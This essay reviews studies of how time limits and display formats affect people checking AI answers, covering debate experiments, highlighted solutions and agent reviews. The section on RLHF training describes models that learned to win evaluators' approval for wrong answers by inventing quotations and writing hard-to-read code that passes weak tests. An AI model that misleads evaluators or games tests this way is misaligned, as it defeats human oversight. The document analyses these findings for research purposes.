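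The extra time made very little difference. Parrish and colleagues write in the main text that varying the limit between 60 and 120 seconds "make[s] virtually no difference" and that judges tended to be slightly less accurate at 120 seconds than at 90. In the appendix, they write that accuracy increased with longer limits, most clearly when judges had only the story. These descriptions could both be right if accuracy rose a little between 60 and 90 seconds and then dipped, but the appendix alone would suggest that judges did best at 120 seconds. The paper gives the accuracy for each limit only in a chart.

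The design makes small differences hard to interpret. No round included both the 60-second and the 120-second limit, so comparing them means comparing different rounds. Judges had more practice by the third round, and judges in the main experiment improved by about four points between their first ten questions and their last ten, so practice alone could make a longer limit look better. The writers had also seen which of their arguments worked and had a financial reason to make the misleading ones more convincing, which could make the longer limit look worse when judges saw the writers' work. The comparisons within the second and third rounds avoid most of these problems, but each covers only 30 extra seconds.

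Still, the pilot weakens the explanation that the arguments failed because judges ignored them for lack of time. If that were the reason, a longer limit should have helped most in the condition with arguments, but the largest gain came with the story alone. Judges in that condition had to find the relevant part of the story themselves, and another half-minute probably allowed them another search or two, whereas judges with snippets already had a list of places to look.

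This also suggests that the benefit of snippets depends on the time limit. If extra time helps judges without snippets more than judges with them, the difference between the two formats shrinks as the limit grows. An experiment with a single short limit would then overstate the value of snippets to someone who has ten minutes. The pilot supports this only weakly because its longest limit was so short. An average reader gets through about 5% of a 5,000-word story in one minute and 10% in two. Accuracy must rise substantially somewhere between two minutes and the hour that careful readers took, and none of the three limits was in that range.

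### Which wrong answers fooled the judges

Parrish and colleagues' judges were right 70.2% of the time when the wrong option was one that had fooled hurried readers, and 62.5% of the time when it was one that careful readers had picked as the best distractor. The researchers had expected the options that fooled hurried readers to fool their judges too, at least when the judges had only the story. That task was almost the same as the QuALITY speed test, with two options instead of four and twice as much time.

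Parrish and colleagues suggest that having more time and fewer options made it easier to search for the answer. They concede that this doesn't explain why accuracy was *highest* on questions selected by the timed test, and say they have no compelling explanation.

The two groups of readers may have picked out different kinds of wrong answer. Some options can fool a person who hasn't found the relevant scene but are obviously wrong to someone who has. Careful readers had seen every scene, so they would tend to name an option that remained plausible after reading, such as one that misinterprets a character's motive. A judge who finds the right scene within 90 seconds can reject the first kind of option but may still fall for the second. The results with snippets fit this account reasonably well. Snippets raised accuracy by 9.8 points on the careful readers' distractors and by 3.8 points on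 the options that had fooled only hurried readers, perhaps because hurried judges could already find the evidence against those options.

The comparison is weakened by its use of different questions, since one group of questions may have been easier. The gap was also much smaller when judges had snippets (1.7 points) or snippets and arguments (3.5 points). If the difference is real, the mistakes people make in 45 seconds are a poor guide even to the mistakes similar people make in 90 seconds, so it would be optimistic to expect them to match the mistakes of people who lack skill.

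### Setting a five-minute limit from pilot times

A single exchange of independent arguments is a limited form of debate, so Parrish and colleagues ran a two-turn study that added rebuttals and allowed more time. They hired ten writers to respond to the existing arguments and recruited 32 judges through a freelancing site. They timed the judges as they read the arguments or just the snippets, then the counter-arguments or their snippets, and finally the story itself. The first two stages had no time limit, and the last allowed up to five minutes. Parrish and colleagues kept the 16 judges who were most accurate after seeing the story and used those judges' times to set the deadline.

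| Stage | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arguments or snippets | 49 s | 73 s | 101 s |
| Counter-arguments or snippets | 35 s | 56 s | 82 s |
| Story | 54 s | 117 s | 195 s |

The five-minute limit, roughly the sum of the third quartiles for the first arguments and the story, was generous to most judges. Experimenters could use the same table to set limits that do interrupt people. A limit of 54 seconds with the story would have cut off about three quarters of the pilot responses, and a limit of 117 seconds about half. Choosing several time budgets this way lets an experimenter report how severe each one is for a particular task and group of judges, which can't be determined from the number of seconds alone.

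The times depend on the judges' ability and preparation. These judges had read all the arguments and given two answers before they saw the story, so they already knew what to look for. They were also the better half of the group. A limit based on their times may be too short for the weaker judges that such experiments are meant to imitate.

In the main experiment, judges always had the story and the snippets, and Parrish and colleagues compared the judges' answers with and without the arguments. Judges could also abstain, and the bonuses initially rewarded this when a judge was less than 60% sure. Parrish and colleagues raised the threshold to 75% after judges proved more confident than expected. The table gives the results after judges saw the second round of material.

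| Condition | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% threshold, no arguments | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% threshold, arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% threshold, no arguments | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% threshold, arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. Counter-arguments didn't help either, as judges were right about as often after seeing them as after the first arguments. With no more than 16 judges, the study could easily have missed a small effect. But arguments didn't improve on snippets in either experiment, one with a deadline of 90 seconds and the other five minutes, and together these results are better evidence against the arguments than either is alone.

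Changing the bonuses mattered more than showing judges arguments. Among judges who saw arguments, wrong choices fell from 20.7% to 13.3% when the bonus threshold rose, though right choices fell as well. Excluding abstentions, accuracy rose from 78% to 83%. The stricter bonuses came later, so practice may have contributed. Even so, when unsure judges have to choose by a deadline, their doubts are recorded as mistakes or lucky guesses.

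### Judges who cannot see the story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same stories and found that debate did help. Judges could not read the story. Skilled human debaters argued for a right and a wrong answer and could reveal short, verified quotations from it. The judge could question them for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile, but each round slightly lowered the judge's score. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% of the time with a single consultant, who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

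*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with a consultant. People who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%.

Both experiments selected questions using the answers people gave under QuALITY's time limit, although their own judges were under no such time pressure. Michael and colleagues used only questions that most of the time-limited readers had got wrong and all the careful readers had got right. Khan and colleagues applied a similar but stricter filter.

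Michael and colleagues list several reasons why their result might differ from that of the timed studies. Their debates could run longer, and their judges could ask questions but had no story to skim. Experiments by Khan and colleagues make the first two less likely to be the main reason, because human judges did equally well whether or not they could question the debaters, and language-model judges did best after only one or two rounds. The missing story is therefore a strong candidate. Someone who can skim the text may learn more from it in 90 seconds than from two arguments of uncertain honesty, but someone without it has to rely on the debaters.

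The studies also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues compared arguments plus snippets with snippets alone, so their control group already had the evidence from both sides. Michael and colleagues compared debate with a consultant who might hide the evidence against a wrong answer. When Khan and colleagues removed the debaters' prose and gave a language-model judge only their quotations, the judge's accuracy rose. All three results are consistent with the view that well-chosen evidence helps judges much more than the arguments around it.

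An example from the two-turn study shows how a judge without the story differs from one with little time. The question is about an alien ship's main concern, and the wrong answer is that it wants to deliver its passengers to bounty hunters. One writer objects that the story never mentions bounty hunters. A judge with the story and 90 seconds can search for "bounty" and settle this almost at once. Without the story, a judge couldn't check the claim even in an afternoon, and can only see whether the opponent quotes a passage that contradicts it.

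Extra time therefore gradually removes the hurried judge's weakness but does little for the judge who can't see the story. The two are also likely to make different mistakes, since the hurried judge misses evidence that would have taken too long to find, while the other misses evidence that nobody reveals. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the wrong judgments in their human consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In Khan and colleagues' debates, 67% of the wrong judgments involved a debater with the right answer who had chosen quotations poorly.

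Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the story from the judge more closely simulates judging AI systems that know much more than people do. This is plausible when the system's advantage is private or specialised knowledge, but less so when the judge can see everything and doesn't understand it, as a layperson might not understand a published proof. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their strong and weak parties differed only in access to information. They also tested a gap in skill by having Claude 2 judge debates between more capable GPT-4 models on exam questions, and the judge did no better than without the debate. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that debate beat direct answering when the judge lacked the text, but that results were mixed on tasks where nothing was hidden.

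In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) read this pattern as a sign that some of the gains on hidden stories came from retrieving evidence, not from better checking. They tested weaker language models as judges of code and logic puzzles, and the judges could see the whole problem and the proposed answer. Adding a critic helped in three of five model pairings, cutting the false acceptance rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. A person with 90 seconds may not have time to check an objection, even if they are able to.

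## Checking answers and programs from a model trained on human approval

In the debate experiments, the researchers assigned one side to argue for a wrong answer. A language model can also learn to defend wrong answers without being told to, if its training rewards whatever people approve of.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to train a model on human approval. People rate the model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then adjust the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) recommends understanding the method mainly through its effect on style. If raters are short of time, they may give high ratings to answers that only look right, and training will then produce more such answers.

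In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people check models' answers and programs under a time limit. After RLHF training, the models had barely improved, but the evaluators accepted many more of their wrong answers and faulty programs. Other researchers later found serious faults in the training for the story questions. These faults affect the evidence about RLHF more than the evidence about hurried checking.

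### Three minutes per answer, ten per program

The story questions came from QuALITY. Each had two options, the right answer and the best distractor, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. The programming problems came from APPS, which has an average of 34 automatic tests per problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem. Both models were small, with about seven billion parameters.

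Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators for the stories, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes to read the question, the model's argument and as much of the passage as they could, and to decide which option was right. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. The researchers sampled 250 questions from each dataset and collected judgments on outputs from before and after training. Evaluators didn't know which version they were judging, and nobody saw the same question twice.

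The researchers started with 45 story evaluators and 20 programmers, gave each of them ten practice items, and dropped those who did badly, especially those who simply agreed with the model. The remaining evaluators were fairly careful, whereas everyday ratings often come from anonymous users who spend about a minute. The false acceptance rates in this experiment may therefore be lower than those of ordinary raters.

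People are too slow to rate every output during training, so the researchers used automatic substitutes. For the stories, they tried two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on judgments that Khan and colleagues had collected in their debate experiments, and the general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward correlated with the evaluators' later judgments (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators' judgments correlated with each other (0.63).

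### More approval, no more right answers

Approval rose by 6.0 percentage points on stories with the task-specific reward, 9.4 with the general reward, and 14.3 on programs. Correctness hardly changed.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
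| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the rise. A few gullible evaluators can't explain it either, because error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward, and nine of the ten programmers.

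Even with the passage in front of them, the evaluators had an error rate of 58.5% on a two-option question, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing. If about half of the model's answers were right, the evaluators must have accepted wrong answers about 17 percentage points more often than right ones.

As a control, the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead of approval and had evaluators judge 160 of the questions. Correctness improved, and false acceptances rose much less. The control is weaker than it looks for the story questions, because the reward ignored the quality of the argument. The arguments were unconvincing, so evaluators often answered "unsure", which the researchers counted as disagreeing with the model. An unsure evaluator therefore never added to the false acceptance rate, even if he could not tell what was wrong with the answer.

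Evaluators rated their confidence in steps from 0% to 100%. After the model was trained, they accepted more wrong answers about stories with complete confidence. On programs, the increase came mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students judging them knew how hard the problems were. Pay complicates the comparison because it favored claiming certainty. At full confidence, a correct judgment of a program earned $9 and a wrong one earned $1. At 75%, the amounts were $4 and $2. Someone with an even chance of being right could therefore expect $5 by claiming certainty and $3 by claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the confidence ratings as probabilities, but since the students could expect to earn less by admitting doubt, the doubt they did admit was probably real.

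### Timed judgments, untimed truth

Wen and colleagues treat the truth as what experts would conclude without a time limit, usually as a group, and ordinary human feedback as what one person concludes under a time limit. The reference answers to the story questions came from groups of untimed readers, and the people who wrote the APPS tests had no deadline. The evaluators, who had three or ten minutes, represent the people whose ratings developers collect.

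As in the 45-second test, everyone on a given task had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes more time would have prevented. The untimed standard can't show this either. QuALITY's careful readers answered from the story alone and never saw the trained model's arguments, so nobody knows how many of them would have been persuaded to abandon the right answer. In the programming task, 34 tests run by a computer are little evidence of what a patient person would notice.

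The published results don't show whether training made errors slower to find or almost impossible for these students to find. If the students had an hour per program, false acceptances might fall to 10% for both versions of the model in the first case. In the second, they might fall to 10% for the original model's programs but stay at 45% for the trained model's.

The recorded times show that the deadlines were tight. Story evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the model, unlike most judges in the 90-second debate study. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, very roughly 3,800 words, so an average reader could finish less than a fifth of one in that time. Programmers averaged 540 of the 600 seconds allowed when checking programs from the model before training, and 558 when checking programs from the trained model. They also wrote slightly more tests, and more varied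 ones, for the trained model's programs.

These figures rule out laziness, as Wen and colleagues argue. But nobody could spend more than 600 seconds, so the 18-second increase may greatly understate how much longer people needed to check the trained model's programs.

### Which errors would more time expose?

The evaluators' written reasons offer some clues. One question was whether the Belphins, who govern the Earth in a science fiction story, are robots or an alien race. The right answer is robots, but the trained model argued for aliens and quoted a passage about the Belphins coming from beyond the stars, which the evaluator accepted as the evidence needed. A reader with time to finish the story would presumably have found out what the Belphins were. Invented quotations should be even easier to expose, since anyone with the passage can look for them. Both versions of the model invented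 evidence, but evaluators found the trained version's inventions more convincing.

Training also removed some clues that a hurried reader could notice without opening the story. The original model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, while the trained model's arguments were more consistent. Subtle errors of logic are harder to classify, because some readers may notice them on a second reading and others may never do so.

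Some of the faulty programs would probably have passed a much longer check, because an evaluator who never thinks of the right test will accept the program however long the limit is. One program from the trained model passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all four that its evaluator wrote. It would have passed four randomly chosen official tests only about once in 200 tries, so the evaluator's tests were clearly of a kind it could handle. Ten more minutes of similar tests would have made the evaluator more confident without exposing the error.

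Unreadable code is a more hopeful case, because extra time might help evaluators check it. For another problem, the original model's program passed 58.1% of the official tests and the trained model's only 32.6%. The original program was structured clearly enough that evaluators spotted a missing condition by reading it. They couldn't follow the trained model's program, so they wrote three tests instead and accepted the program when it passed them. With half an hour, a competent programmer might have traced the logic by hand.

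The deadline also affected what the model learned. A reward for passing two easy tests imitates an evaluator who has time to write two or three. If evaluators could write ten, a reward that imitated them would be stricter and would produce different programs. Giving people more time with the existing programs would show how quickly they find these particular errors, but not how well they would judge a model trained on approval from evaluators who also had more time.

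### The dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, re-ran the story training with the general reward and the original code. As before, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained models each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The researchers found this suspicious and went through the code.

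They found that it cut the stories very short. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened versions, and it classified more than 86% as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward models did not receive the story. A model trained this way can seldom work out the right answer, and the reward model can't check whether it has, so the only reliable way to get a higher reward is to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose above 70% and the misleading pattern disappeared.

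Chandna and colleagues published their critique with a reply from Wen and colleagues, who said that flawed rewards were part of the design, that they had never prompted the model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so, and that many companies with limited computing power also shorten their inputs. Wen and colleagues had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long article, and they pointed out that earlier debate experiments had hidden the story too.

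That last defence equates a lack of information with a lack of time. Unlike a hurried person with the passage, the reward model couldn't look up a suspicious quotation. It also didn't have the verified quotations that judges in the debate experiments relied on. The training signal was therefore weaker than the judgments of the hurried people it was supposed to represent, and the critics are right that this makes the experiment poor evidence about how often ordinary RLHF misleads people.

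Chandna and colleagues go too far, though, when they attribute the effect entirely to the missing text. In a further run, they cut the stories again but kept the newer model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the model or prompts must also have mattered. They also didn't test the task-specific reward or repeat the human experiment.

The critique therefore doesn't change the fact that evaluators with three minutes and the passage accepted about two thirds of the wrong answers when shown these arguments. It does change the likely mix of errors. A model that can't see the story is likely to invent evidence, and invented evidence is among the easiest kinds to expose with a few more minutes. Extra time might help less against a properly trained model.

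The programming result is more reliable. Chandna and colleagues found that the training code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people struggle to read. They did not retrain that model, but they would be "somewhat surprised" if these limits explained most of the effect.

They also accept that training on approval can create an incentive to mislead, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides other evidence for this. It found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, while also increasing empty rhetoric, unverified claims and other misleading language on a marketplace benchmark. It didn't test whether people with a deadline could tell right answers from wrong ones.

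### How long does it take to check a program?

Programmers choose to spend less than ten minutes checking smaller pieces of code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are short checks that raise an error if a function's result breaks a stated rule. Working at their own pace, they recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, a false acceptance rate of 51%. They were about equally confident in both cases.

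Programmers took an average of 123.0 seconds when they caught an incorrect assertion and 97.1 seconds when they wrongly accepted one. Those who caught an error may have taken longer because they already suspected one, so the difference doesn't show that another 26 seconds would have prevented the wrong acceptances. In a follow-up with ten programmers who thought aloud, those who rejected an assertion usually tried an example that would break it, but mostly to confirm a suspicion they already had. Only 10% of programmers caught one incorrect assertion that fails when a list contains the same number twice, and someone who never thinks of repeated numbers has no reason to keep looking.

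Experiments on writing tests are closer to what Wen and colleagues' students were doing. *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025) gave 31 master's students an hour to write tests and find defects in a set of Java classes, and notes that an earlier replication suggested results might improve with more time. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, combined four experiments that did vary time pressure. They found that it significantly increased the tendency to write tests that confirm specified behavior rather than tests of situations the specification doesn't mention.

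That suggests longer limits would help students think of more unusual tests, but the original experiment in the series suggests the gain would be modest. One group of 21 students had 30 minutes and another had 60. The 60-minute group wrote 23 more tests in total, 21 of which were confirming. Six of its members stopped early.

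## Studies that record both accuracy and checking time

Kaufman and Murali's programmers decided for themselves when to stop checking, and they spent longer on the errors they caught than on the ones they missed. Several recent studies comparing answer formats also let readers stop when they feel ready, sometimes within a generous time limit, and record both their accuracy and their time. Measuring both should reveal more than measuring either alone, but the results are hard to interpret because a format can change how long people are willing to look as well as how much they notice while looking.

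### Highlighted facts

In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had language models mark the key facts in a question and then mark the same facts wherever they reappeared in the worked solution. Each fact appeared to readers in the same color in both places, so they could easily trace a number in the solution back to the question.

For the human test, the researchers picked 60 correct and 60 incorrect solutions, half of them to arithmetic word problems and half to questions about a short passage. They made a plain version of each by deleting only the highlights. They randomly assigned 63 students to the highlighted or the plain version. Each student judged ten solutions, with up to two minutes for each and no scratch paper.

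| Format | Average time | Accuracy on correct solutions | Accuracy on incorrect solutions | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 47.26 s | 84.48% | 54.83% | 45.17% |
| Plain | 62.38 s | 78.82% | 72.21% | 27.79% |

Students with highlights took 24% less time and called solutions correct more often, whether or not they were. On a balanced set, that lowers accuracy from 75.5% to 69.7%.

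The loss on incorrect solutions is better established than the gain on correct ones. Students varied a lot, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points. If the two groups were about the same size, the loss is roughly 2.6 times the difference that chance would typically produce, and the gain is only about 0.9 times that difference.

Some errors students accepted suggest what went wrong. In one passage, a football kicker makes field goals of 46 and 19 yards in the fourth quarter and then a 37-yard goal that ends the game. The model counted two goals and didn't highlight the third. A reader who compared only the colored phrases would have found that they all matched. In another solution, the highlighted facts were right, but the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097.

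The scoring may exaggerate the difference. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the answer as "incorrect", which counts as a success if the solution was wrong and a failure if it was right. Students with plain solutions were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often, and this rule would then produce the pattern in the table even if highlights had no effect on judgment. The rule is unlikely to explain the whole gap on incorrect solutions, though, because timeouts would have to be at least 17 percentage points more common with plain text, and the average reader needed only about half the limit.

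### When accepting more looks like accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so an equal mix of correct and incorrect solutions isn't what people meet in practice. Let *p* be the share of solutions that are correct. Highlights raise overall accuracy when

84.48*p* + 54.83(1 − *p*) > 78.82*p* + 72.21(1 − *p*)

which simplifies to 5.66*p* > 17.38(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.754. Highlights therefore help overall only if more than about 75% of the solutions are correct. The researchers applied the same reasoning to 17 datasets and estimated an average gain of 3.33 points. For SpartQA, a set of questions on which the models were right between 47% and 72% of the time, they estimated a loss for all five models.

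The calculation is right, but overall accuracy is a strange goal here. If a model is right 90% of the time, readers would judge 81.5% of its solutions correctly with highlights and 78.2% without them. Someone who accepted every solution without reading it would score 90%. This beats both groups whenever more than about 78% of solutions are correct, so highlights give the best score of the three only when between 75% and 78% are correct.

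In 1,000 solutions from the 90% model, highlights would prevent about 51 needless rejections but let through about 17 more errors. That tradeoff may be acceptable for homework help but not for drug doses.

### Did the readers stop too soon?

The students with highlights may have caught fewer errors simply because they spent 15 fewer seconds looking. To estimate how much this could explain, a rough model can assume that highlights don't affect how fast people find errors and that a reader has the same chance each second of noticing any error he hasn't yet found. Catching 72.2% of errors in 62.4 seconds implies a chance of about 2% per second. At that rate, the reader would have caught 62% by 47.3 seconds. Stopping sooner would then account for about 10 of the 17 lost points, and the highlights would have to account for the rest, perhaps by drawing attention away from the errors.

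Alternatively, students with plain solutions may have found nearly everything they were going to find in the first 40 seconds and used the remaining time to make sure. In that case, stopping at 47 seconds didn't reduce accuracy, and the highlights caused the whole loss. *On the Importance of the Speed-Ability Trade-Off*, a paper on the theory of testing, describes a similar curve for test-takers, whose measured ability rises as they work more slowly and then levels off. The two averages for each format don't show which part of the curve the students were on.

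People can also stop checking sooner for reasons mostly unrelated to how easy an answer is to check. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. Each person received three responses, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions. For half the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. These people felt better understood, spent less time reviewing the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones.

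Anyone in either group could have found the fault by comparing the response with the instructions. The questions changed how much people thought they needed to check. Someone who looked only at the times might have concluded that the questions made the responses easier to check. But the researchers never told participants to look for errors, so the effect could be smaller among people hired to check.

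### Diagrams, code and step-by-step displays

Results are easier to interpret when a format is both faster and more accurate. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that people checked grade-school mathematics solutions faster and more accurately with each of three interactive displays than with ordinary text. One display showed the text a step at a time, another showed code-like lines that the reader could play through, and the third showed a diagram with arrows linking the quantities. All three placed the problem beside the solution, with a short summary and matching colors.

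The researchers recruited 129 undergraduates and excluded four whose average time per solution was below 20 seconds or above 400. Each of the remaining 125 used one format to judge ten solutions. If they thought a solution was wrong, they also had to name the faulty step. They had no time limit.

| Format | Accuracy | Faulty step identified | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
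| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

Every student saw one correct solution and nine incorrect ones, so answering "incorrect" every time would have scored 90%, more than any group scored. A format could therefore raise accuracy just by making students more suspicious, and one correct solution per student is too few to estimate how often they would reject correct solutions.

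The diagram did help people find errors, though, and the published averages are enough to prove it. Since nine tenths of the solutions were wrong,

accuracy = 0.1 × (correct acceptance rate) + 0.9 × (share of errors caught)

Students with the diagram caught a larger share of the errors than students with plain text. To reach 85.6% accuracy, the diagram group must have caught at least 84.0% of the errors, even if they accepted every correct solution. The plain-text group can have caught at most 81.7%, even if they rejected every correct solution. The same calculation is inconclusive for the other two displays. The figures for naming the faulty step are further evidence for all three, because a student who is merely suspicious won't often pick the right step out of four to seven.

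The evidence on speed is much weaker. Individual times varied by about 40 seconds around each average, and none of the differences between pairs of formats was statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues report a significant overall difference in time, but they print the same test result for accuracy, for naming the faulty step and for time, which is almost certainly a copying error. The safest reading is that the diagram improved accuracy without noticeably increasing checking time.

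This result is still enough to make the diagram the better format under the conditions tested. If extra time doesn't make readers less accurate, students with the diagram would have done at least as well had they spent as long as those with plain text. This argument applies only to times of about a minute. Someone with 15 seconds might spend it all working out the diagram's layout, and someone with ten minutes might find every error in plain text.

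Oddly, colors accompanied better error detection here but worse detection in the study of highlights that inspired them. The summary, the layout and the step-by-step controls may explain the difference, and the task may also have mattered. Students who meet an error nine times out of ten, and have to say where it is, have good reason to keep reading even when nothing looks wrong. The interactive displays might work less well with a model that is usually right.

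In an earlier and much smaller test for *TROVE* (Wang, Neubig and Fried, 2024), six people checked programs that answered questions about tables. When the programs used only basic functions, people were 77% accurate and took an average of 25.5 seconds. With a small library of reusable functions, they did better on both measures, reaching 87% in 17.5 seconds. When the model wrote new helper functions for each question, they reached 88% but took 30.7 seconds. That result is harder to interpret, because the new functions may have made the programs clearer, or people may have caught more errors because they looked for longer.

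### Passages, explanations or the whole document

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) varied the evidence that people received alongside an answer. An AI system had filled in a table about three science articles on threatened animals, with entries such as the location of the study and its main finding. Its real answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones and mixed these in until about 30% of the answers were wrong. They divided 162 people equally among three kinds of support:

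- the full article
- the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording
- an AI-written explanation of the answer

Each person judged 15 answers. People with the passages or the explanation couldn't open the article.

The researchers report overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. With 70% of the answers correct, these two figures determine both acceptance rates. If *A* is accuracy and *R* is the share accepted,

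false acceptance rate = (0.3 − *A* + *R*) / 0.6

correct acceptance rate = (*A* + *R* − 0.3) / 1.4

The last two columns of the table come from these formulas. They are approximate because 30% was an average.

| Support | Average time | Accuracy | Accepted | Correct acceptance rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 s | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
| Passages | 33.0 s | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
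| AI explanation | 25.4 s | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

The differences in overall accuracy weren't statistically significant. But people with the AI explanation accepted about three in five wrong answers, more than twice the share accepted by people with the article, and Irons and colleagues found this difference highly significant. On a balanced set, accuracy would have been about 82% with either the article or the passages and 69% with the explanation. People were about equally confident in all three groups.

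In this case, stopping too soon is probably not the main reason people missed errors. Someone who has read a one-sided explanation twice has nothing else to consult, so another minute would help little. The instructions made errors harder to catch by telling participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, when the researchers had actually asked that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway. The result is good evidence that people trust what they believe is an independent check, but weaker evidence about explanations that are labeled honestly.

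*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness (2023)* had already found a similar pattern among 80 crowdworkers checking factual claims. They worked faster with AI explanations than with a search engine and were about equally accurate overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Explanations that argued both sides reduced this problem, but people were not significantly more accurate with them than with the search engine.

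Passages seem to work better than the full article, since people judged a balanced set just as accurately in 28% less time. They may work less well for answers that draw on several parts of an article, such as a list of threats to an animal. Accuracy on those answers was somewhat lower with passages, though the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The times cover only answers that people judged correctly, so they exclude the time people spent before accepting a wrong answer.

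### Reviewing an agent's work

Checking takes longer when an AI agent has visited several websites to produce an answer. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people review such an agent's record of its work. In an exploratory study, 12 people reviewed finished tasks using different summaries. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, they were 57% accurate and took an average of 391 seconds. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they were 77% accurate and took an average of 525 seconds.

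People checked more accurately with the list but took two minutes longer, so the extra time could explain the extra accuracy. The different tasks used with each format could also explain it. The participants' comments are more informative than the averages. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed that process without the details that contained the errors.

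The researchers then built an interface around the list, linked each item to the relevant part of the record, and compared it with the agent's existing display. Another 12 people, all employees of a large technology company, reviewed four tasks with each interface. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, but people could continue. They could also search the web themselves.

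| Measure | Existing display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time, all answers | 232.9 s | 221.3 s |
| Average time, errors caught | 270.8 s | 229.6 s |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Each accuracy figure covers 48 judgments, so the gain of four percentage points amounts to two judgments. The published averages imply that both were judgments of correct answers, since people rejected two correct answers with the existing display and none with the new interface. They caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new interface did not change the false acceptance rate of 46%.

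People caught those 13 errors about 41 seconds faster on average. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treat this as a medium-sized effect, but the range of plausible values includes no effect. If the effect is real, the interface saves time without adding errors, at least for people who have around four minutes and know that someone is testing them. The rise in confidence is a reason to doubt that this would last, because people who feel surer of wrong answers have less reason to keep looking. Several participants also said they would check less carefully in everyday work.

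### Why chosen times cannot replace assigned ones

People spend longer on harder items, so sorting the judgments in studies like these by how long they took doesn't give a valid time–accuracy curve. Suppose readers take 30 seconds over easy solutions and judge 95% of them correctly, and take 90 seconds over hard ones and judge 60% correctly. A plot of these judgments would suggest that longer checking makes people less accurate, even if every reader would have improved with more time on every solution. Readers also differ, and a careful one may be both slower and better at mathematics, which would make extra time look more useful than it is.

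Comparing the average times of two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem but has another: groups with very different checking habits can have the same average. In the rough model used for the highlights, a group whose members all check for 60 seconds catches 71% of errors. If half of them check for 20 seconds and half for 100, the average is still 60 seconds, but the group catches only 60%. A format that bored some readers and absorbed others could therefore look less clear, because its readers caught fewer errors, even if the average time stayed the same.

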